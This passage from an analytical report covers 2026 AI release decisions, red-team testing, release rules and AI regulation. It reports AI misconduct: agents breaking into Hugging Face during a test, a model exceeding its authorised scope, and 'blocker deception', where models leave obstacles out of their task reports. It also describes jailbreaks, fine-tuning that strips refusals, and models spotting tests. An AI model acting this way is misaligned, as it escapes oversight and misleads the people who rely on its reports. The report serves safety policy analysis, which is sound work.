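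### Public release with functions held back: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went further towards a public release with a model it considered at least as dangerous. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* explains that a model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deploying it.

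In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released GPT-6 Astra to the public anyway. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for weaknesses and writes patches, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to more functions and planned to widen that access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. It later added GPT-6 Cyber, a configuration for authorised research into security flaws. Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI trained it to attack only the targets a researcher has permission to test. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task in a test.

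OpenAI blocked these functions in the public model, which has learned to refuse requests for exploits but can still write them. A jailbreak could therefore restore the functions. Splitting them between configurations reduces the risk only as far as the public version's safeguards withstand attack, so that version needs the same adaptive red teaming as any other public release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports static and multi-turn jailbreak tests. Based on offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks, OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges. The comparison is useful, but AISI's experts broke Sol's cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. "Significantly more robust" could mean that an expert needs a few more hours to break Astra's safeguards, or a few more weeks. M's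 group could spend the extra hours but not the extra weeks. Campus Technology adds that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, which matters for any safeguard that relies on reading it.

OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI released both on 17 November and rated both Critical in cybersecurity. In an internal test on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In tests by the outside firm Irregular, no model could break into a fully protected target.

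OpenAI responded by making the models refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae reports that this blocks some legitimate research into security flaws, and that OpenAI concedes the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Defenders using the public version therefore got less help than before, although the model was more capable. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with reporting the weakness plainly but called the fix partial. He also pointed to signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often than its predecessor did. If a model refuses more readily when it recognises a test, its safeguards will look stronger in testing than they are.

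An outside test found another weakness before the launch. On 26 October, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with the biology classifiers off and one with no biological safeguards at all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the classifiers were off. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November. An updated model refused every request on that test. Every version had refused these requests when the full set of safeguards was on.

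SecureBio found this only because it could test the refusal training without the classifiers that hid its failure. But the schedule was tight. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and the perfect score came on a test that OpenAI had just learned about.

### Delay: Anthropic's postponed launches

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two delays, which some news reports merged. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, links a six-week delay to a model's public release. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, say the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved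 the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and may move it again.

Anthropic's delay to releases is a separate decision from its six-week delay to training, and has no stated length. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also distinguishes the two. Anthropic postponed the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, in Amodei's words, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It also delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

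This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer holding back a launch because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. However, Amodei's explanation gives outsiders little to check. The classifiers might have missed too many attacks, blocked too many legitimate users, or failed against one jailbreak that Anthropic couldn't fix, and each problem would need a different solution. He also didn't give the standard the classifiers failed to meet, so nobody outside the company will know whether they meet it when the models come out.

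Anthropic gave a different reason for the training delay. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Business Today, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring. A claim like M's assumes that the attacker doesn't have the weights, and better protection of the weights supports that assumption.

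A developer that delays a release loses revenue and possibly its lead. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if red teams could reliably break M's safeguards and the developer launched six weeks before it had a fix, M would add about 0.052 successful attacks in that time (0.45 × 6/52), slightly more than the developer will tolerate in a year. A delay therefore does much more to prevent attacks if a fix is likely within weeks than if the developer waits six weeks and releases the model with the same weakness.

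In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when one company shows responsible practices are possible, competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. That may be true of a delayed release, which everyone can see, but rivals can't copy a standard for classifiers that Anthropic hasn't published.

### Withholding: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra largely because of the model's own behaviour, rather than the threat from attackers. In September 2026 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she described a trade-off in which a model that persists when a task gets difficult is more likely to overstep its permission, while one that never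 oversteps may give up too early. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

Jailbreak testing would not have exposed this fault, because an ordinary user could run into it with an ordinary request. A clean result from 26 red teams is therefore not enough for M's developer to justify release. The developer also needs a separate claim about what M might do without being asked, and separate tests of that claim.

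OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 but published no scores with Jain's statement. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models showed more "blocker deception" than GPT-6 Astra, meaning they more often left out obstacles when reporting on a task. That sounds close to one of the two faults OpenAI had given as reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been better than GPT-6.1 on this point, or its other strengths may have outweighed the fault. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it.

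In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations extensive access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will check whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce and Goodfire will also work on alignment. Reports from these organisations could make future decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 easier for outsiders to judge, but would be less useful for judging decisions that depend on the risk of jailbreaks.

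### Publishing the weights

Open weights are the hardest release to justify, because an attacker can retrain the model and the developer can neither monitor its use nor take it back. Removing refusals is cheap. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while preserving its general abilities.

For an open release of M, *p* is therefore close to 1, so the added risk is nine times the tolerance until defenders catch up. To publish the weights, the developer would have to return to an argument from incapability and show that M raises a group's chance of success from 0.1% to no more than 0.2%, even after the group retrains it.

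OpenAI tried to make this kind of argument in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and good training infrastructure. In what they called malicious fine-tuning, they trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they let it run code and trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems.

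The retrained gpt-oss model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both fields. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

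This was a much better test than checking whether the released model refused harmful requests, because OpenAI assumed that those refusals would disappear. OpenAI was also a stronger attacker than most, since few criminal groups could match its training methods. If OpenAI couldn't push the model above the threshold in 2025, M's group probably couldn't have either.

But the conclusion depends on several things that could change or be wrong, including o3's rating. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent its precautionary High rating partly because small gains can add up. An attacker can also look for such gains by giving an open model better tools or combining it with other models. Using competitors' open models as a baseline also lets small increases in risk accumulate.

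A more serious problem is that a fine-tuning test shows only how close a model is to the threshold on the day of the test. OpenAI estimated the worst case with the training methods, data and tools of August 2025, but people can keep retraining gpt-oss with whatever becomes available later. If OpenAI repeated the test today and got a worse result, it could warn people but not withdraw the model. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs a wide margin below the threshold.

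Later work suggests a way to make the model itself harder to misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering material on biological threats out of the training data before training a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text, far more than models protected only after training, with no noticeable loss of general ability. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker who can find the right documents would bypass much of the protection. The method is also harder to apply to M, because much of the knowledge needed to attack a network is also needed to program or defend one.

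### A release rule for model M

None of these five cases came with a published rule that would have let an outsider predict the decision from the test results. M's developer can write such a rule before its red teams start. This one uses the invented figures from the earlier calculations:

| What the tests show | Decision |
|---|---|
| All 26 teams fail to break the safeguards | Release M to the public in the configuration they attacked |
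| The five pilot teams fail, and the developer can't pay for more | Offer M, with its safeguards on, to vetted customers, if no more than about 12 attack groups a year are likely to get hold of an account |
| A team succeeds, and a fix looks possible within weeks | Delay, fix the weakness and restart the count |
| Teams keep succeeding after each fix | Withhold M, or retrain it to be less capable at attacking networks |
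| After adversarial fine-tuning, M raises a group's chance of success to well below 0.2% | Consider publishing the weights |

The limit of 12 groups follows from the 45% upper bound that five failed attempts support. The limit is higher than the 5.6 takeovers allowed for the version without safeguards because a group that gets into an account would still have to break M. Blocking some functions doesn't have its own row because a public version of M that refuses to write exploits is a new configuration, which needs to pass the test in the first row before release.

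The rule covers only misuse by groups like the one in M's claim. The developer also requires M to pass tests for staying within authorised limits, so a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's would stop any of these releases. It names one executive who can refuse a launch and who doesn't report to the person responsible for sales.

Commercial pressure to launch will be strongest when the model narrowly fails the test, for example if one of the 26 teams breaks M in its last week. Under the rule, the developer then has to fix the weakness and start the test again. It may launch anyway, perhaps because a rival has released something similar. But if it published the rule beforehand, it will have to explain why it didn't follow the rule.

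## How governments could tie approval to attacker effort

Model M's developer wrote its own release rule, so if it breaks the rule, it only has to explain itself. A government could make such a rule legally binding, so that the developer could release M to the public only after showing that the model's safeguards could withstand an attacker with a stated budget. As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had done this. Their rules call for plans, tests or audits, and mostly let the developer choose which attacker to consider.

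### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses one. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It doesn't specify what kind of attacker to test against, how many hours testers must spend, or what result would bar a release.

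The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) adds detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Four of its commitments bear on a release decision:

- Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the relevant misuse actors.
- Safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model.
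- Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.
- The developer must say how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method and allow a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The duty to match misuse actors comes close to a scoped risk claim. M's developer could meet it by describing the group with 200 hours and $20,000 and hiring testers who are at least as capable. But a less careful developer could describe a lone novice with one afternoon, and accept a 30% chance that the novice breaks the safeguards. The European Commission's AI Office receives a report on each model around the time of release and could object to that choice, but it doesn't approve models in advance. After release, the Commission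 can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What American rules require

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on frontier models, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

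Early access under the order depends on what a model can do, not on how well its safeguards hold, so two models with the same hacking abilities would get the same treatment even if one was much harder to jailbreak. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the framework as voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. A later government could use them to test safeguards.

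On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The Accord doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, so two companies could both comply even if one had its safeguards attacked for five weeks and the other for five hours.

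KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) lists the three states that have passed laws on frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure requirements. In 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require third-party safety auditors.

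| Rule | Who tests | Before or after release | Against what attacker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | Both | The relevant misuse actors, as the developer describes them | Fines; the Commission can request a restriction or recall |
| US order of June 2026 | The federal government, if the developer agrees | Before release to trusted partners | None, since the test measures cyber capability | No penalty for declining |
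| White House Accord | The developer and an outside auditor or evaluator | Both | None specified | Reports to a board committee; no legal force |
| State laws | The developer; in Illinois, third-party auditors too | California requires a published summary by release | California and New York specify none | Civil penalties in California and New York |

These rules may soon change. California enacted two more laws in September. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go much further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have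 the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The most developed of several bills before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the Associated Press expects them to have difficulty legislating, partly because Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

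### A fixed minimum test

The simplest way to make approval depend on safeguards would be to require every model above some capability level to pass the same static test. A regulator could adopt something like FAR.AI's standard, which costs a few thousand dollars per run and has a clear pass mark. Such a rule would have held back Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the configurations FAR.AI tested, so even a cheap test could force large companies to strengthen their safeguards.

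The main objection to an approval test is that developers would train their models to pass it. A regulator can make this harder by drawing a new sample of attacks for each test and keeping it secret until the test is over. It also has to limit retakes. Suppose a model with weak safeguards has a 30% chance of passing by luck on each independent try. A developer allowed three tries would then have about a 66% chance of passing at least once.

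Real attackers adapt, and new samples don't solve that problem. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed FAR.AI's test, yet researchers found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. A regulator can therefore reasonably refuse a model that fails a fixed test, but shouldn't approve one just because it passes. If a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the model would instead need to pass a test of adversarial fine-tuning.

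Someone has to be responsible for the test and keep it current. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for mandatory independent auditing and for binding standards set by the government, not AI companies. FAR.AI, which signed the letter, has relevant expertise, but a regulator that adopted its test would have to take over revising it. Otherwise, a private organisation would in effect decide which models reach the market.

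### Reviewing the developer's own claim

A regulator could instead ask each developer for a scoped risk claim and supporting evidence, then accept or reject the claim. This approach can account for things a standard test ignores, such as account bans, monitoring and the rules about who gets access. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would require each very large developer to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". That organisation would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

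The obvious weakness is that the company bound by the claim also writes it. M's case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose its developer had assumed 25 attempts a year instead of 50, and a 0.5% chance of success with the unguarded model instead of 1% (all invented figures). Nobody could prove either new figure wrong, but the limit on *p* would rise from about 11% to 50%:

25 × (0.005 − 0.001) × *p* = 0.1*p* ≤ 0.05

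Five red teams would then have to try and fail, rather than 26, and the developer would save $630,000.

A government can answer this objection by setting some of the inputs. A developer has no special knowledge of how many groups will attempt an attack, and it shouldn't decide how much harm the public will tolerate. The regulator could publish figures for both, along with the smallest attacker budget it will consider. The developer would still estimate how much its unguarded model adds to an attacker's chances, since that depends on the model, and outside testers could check the estimate. Using the same published inputs also makes claims comparable, because two developers that report the same *p* would be referring to the same attacker.

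The regulator's figures would also be guesses, but they would be public and apply to everyone, so researchers could argue for better ones without persuading each company separately.

### Testing by a government institute or licensed auditor

Some proposals would have someone other than the developer do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would keep an advanced AI system off the market until it met federal safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a testing programme at the Department of Energy that would include red teaming and third-party evaluations.

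Governments may not have enough testers or time. A full test of M takes 5,200 hours. One full-time tester can work about 170 hours in a 30-day window, such as the one in the June order, so M alone would need about 31 testers. If one of them found a jailbreak in the last week, there would be no time to fix it and repeat the test. An institute that had to test 40 configurations a year (an invented number) would need 208,000 hours, the work of roughly 120 people. At M's invented rate of $150 an hour, this would cost about $31 million a year. Finding the people would be harder than finding the money, because the institute would be competing with AI companies to hire them.

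Licensed private auditors could do some of the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing them instead of funding a government centre to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet and somebody has to invent them quickly. It points out that the best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal requirement to hire auditors would attract investment and talent.

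The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects in its markup of one proposal for federal rules that the most important requirements rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Creating both would take years, and the proposal covers that work in single sentences. If developers must hire auditors before there are enough competent ones, they will hire whoever is available, and M's safeguards will look strong if a weak auditor fails to break them.

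A government can avoid much of this by phasing in the requirement. It could start with the static screen and five pilot teams, which M's developer expects to cost $165,000 in total, and add teams as more auditors qualify. It could require auditors to break an older system with known weaknesses before licensing them. A government institute could then retest a random sample of the models that private auditors had passed, which would take far fewer people than testing them all.

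Auditors also need some independence from the companies they judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own verification organisation, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

An industry critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the FRONTIER Act's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is fair for auditors who inspect a company's records or read the exact wording of its classifier policies. The June order already provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules when the government gets early access, and a law on auditors could do the same. The concern hardly applies to the teams that estimate *p*, because they need only the access an ordinary customer has.

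The law shouldn't make approval depend only on whether testers break the safeguards, whoever the testers are. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so a rule that required its experts to fail would stop every release. The regulator would learn more from how many hours the experts needed and how often teams with M's assumed budget succeeded.

### A scale that rises with capability

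A single standard for all models would be too strict for weak ones or too lax for strong ones. A graded scale avoids this by requiring more resistance to attack from more dangerous models, much as Common Criteria certifies products against stronger or weaker classes of attacker. The table below shows what such a scale could look like if a government adopted M's invented assumptions: 50 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success without the model, a tolerance of 0.05 added successes a year and $30,000 per red team.

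| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Highest acceptable *p* | Teams that must all fail | Cost of the teams' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No limit | None | None |
| 0.5% | 25% | 11 | $330,000 |
| 1% (model M) | 11% | 26 | $780,000 |
| 3% | 3.4% | 86 | $2.6 million |
| 10% | 1.0% | 296 | $8.9 million |

Red teaming stops being practical towards the bottom of the table. A regulator is unlikely to find 296 independent teams with the right skills, so for a model that needs that many, it would have to restrict access or require the developer to remove some of the capability. If a model becomes useful to experts as well as novices, the law should also assume an attacker with more than 200 hours and $20,000.

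*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in mid-November 2026 and names no author, combines graded hazard levels for AI models with government testers who work inside the companies. The US standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards that each requires. The proposal models these levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

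Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large financial institutions. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. They would examine only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions.

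Resident examiners would solve part of the time problem. They could follow a model from training onwards, so they wouldn't have only the last 30 days to learn how it worked, and they would notice if the developer loosened a classifier after release. But the proposal doesn't connect approval to attacker effort. It doesn't specify which attackers safeguards must withstand at each level or how examiners would measure resistance. It also doesn't give examiners explicit power to stop a release, and the penalties it specifies concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions.

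Amodei's November outline for legislation would also put evaluators inside companies, with "employee-like access", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Unlike the hazard-level proposal, it would let the government block models that independent testing found unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before developing their models further.

Six months is very little time to write hazard levels for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage its risks, and describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature. The comparison with pathogens is also imperfect, because a single prompt posted online can defeat a model's safeguards everywhere at once, whereas a laboratory's containment fails at one site. An agency could still publish provisional levels and revise them as evidence came in. The proposal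 would have agencies test the levels against real incidents, which is a sensible start, but serious attacks are too rare to show whether the highest levels are strict enough.

### Approval without a published standard

An approval system becomes arbitrary if a developer can't find out in advance what would satisfy it. The United States came close to having such a system in 2026. When Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to its Mythos model, the White House objected, according to a computer scientist's commentary in Westword. The benchmark in the June order is classified, and the government later put export controls on Claude Fable 5. Techzine calls the American approach ad hoc and suggests that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 because the treatment of Fable 5 had alarmed it.

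Officials have good reason to keep attack methods secret, but they can publish the attacker's budget, the highest acceptable *p* and the appeal procedure without revealing any prompts.

The *Westword* commentary describes a more basic difficulty, which is that the field can't easily define what measures would make a model safe to use. This is a strong argument against a law that lists particular safeguards, such as a certain kind of classifier, but a weaker one against a standard based on attacker effort. Under that standard, the regulator would need to know only how often suitable red teams get past the safeguards, not which safeguards work, and the developer could meet the standard in any way it liked.

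Courts can also protect against arbitrary decisions, but requiring a judge's approval makes it harder to block a model. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

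This would prevent ad hoc decisions like those of 2026, but the government would have to show that M was dangerous, rather than the developer having to show that M was safe, as in a safety case. Even if every group could get past M's safeguards, M would add 0.45 successful attacks a year, or about one every 27 months. A judge might not consider that near-term. If each attack did $50 million of damage and injured nobody, the department couldn't block M.

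Other bills also reserve their strongest powers for emergencies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Three House members outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

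Emergency powers are useful after a model turns out to be much more dangerous than expected. They are a poor substitute for a release standard, because a model whose safeguards are too weak may not look like an emergency until someone uses it in an attack.

### Small firms and foreign rivals

M's full test programme costs $795,000, which is about 0.16% of yearly revenue for a company that makes $500 million and about 16% for one that makes $5 million. Strict rules could therefore mean that only the largest developers can release capable models, and those developers may also have helped to write the rules. *Techzine* raises this worry about Anthropic's proposed scheme for classifying jailbreaks, saying the scheme could lead to regulatory capture.

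Most American proposals deal with the cost by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act requires verification only for "very large" developers. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects start-ups, but attackers can misuse a dangerous model whatever its developer earns. It would be better to scale the testing requirement with the model's capability. A start-up with a weak model would need little or no testing, and one with a model as dangerous as M would need the full programme. The government could subsidise the full programme, or the start-up could run only the five-team pilot and limit access to vetted customers.

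It is also unclear whether safeguard tests favour large companies. The two models that failed FAR.AI's static test came from xAI and Google. A public standard might even help small developers with good safeguards, because they now have no recognised way to prove that their models are harder to break than a famous competitor's.

Foreign competition is harder to answer. *Techzine* doubts that anyone could make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow American rules, and compares bans on their open models to an endless game of whack-a-mole. A government can require a foreign company to pass the same test before it sells a hosted model in that country, much as the EU applies the AI Act's duties to foreign companies. It can't do much about weights that people have already downloaded. If one of those models were as useful to attackers as M, strict rules for M would prevent few attacks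 and still burden legitimate users.

That is a reason to keep the tests quick and to spend money on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, but it is a weaker reason to have no standard. The most capable models have tended to come from a few American companies, with open models following later. While that gap lasts, attackers can get the newest capabilities only by breaking the safeguards on a hosted model or stealing its weights, and defenders can use the time to fix the flaws they find with the model.

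## Responding when a jailbreak is found after release

Even if all 26 red teams fail to break model M, someone else may succeed a week after launch. The developer then has to judge how serious the jailbreak is, how quickly to fix it, and whether to keep offering M in the meantime. Anthropic and the US government faced these questions over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without an agreed way to answer them, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks.

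### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the less guarded version, only to a few trusted organisations. Testers had jailbroken Fable 5 before its release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS that draws on Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

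Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. CNAS says the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

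On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

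### Three views of the same jailbreak

Anthropic argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only enabled routine defensive work. It says the new classifier nevertheless blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

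The government published much less of its reasoning. It attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and CyberScoop writes that the report alarmed the administration. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. White House adviser David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix it and Fable 5 would return to general release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the model returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. The executive order signed that month states that it does not create any mandatory preclearance.

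Outside reviewers were mostly unconvinced that the jailbreak justified the response, but they had limited evidence. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had given her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). CNAS treated the severity as unresolved. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

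Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. If a jailbreak gets a model to find easy flaws, other models will find them too, even if the same jailbreak could also help find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results for harder targets. The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's account, because its list of permitted and blocked uses, published after the return, includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block.

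The 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique, so it is weak evidence about variants of that technique. Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Either AISI's jailbreak didn't meet Anthropic's definition of "universal", or Anthropic didn't count jailbreaks from before the launch.

### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. If a classifier blocked only requests that were ambiguous or harmful, any small error would let an ambiguous one through. Anthropic calls the extra requests it blocks the "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

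Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
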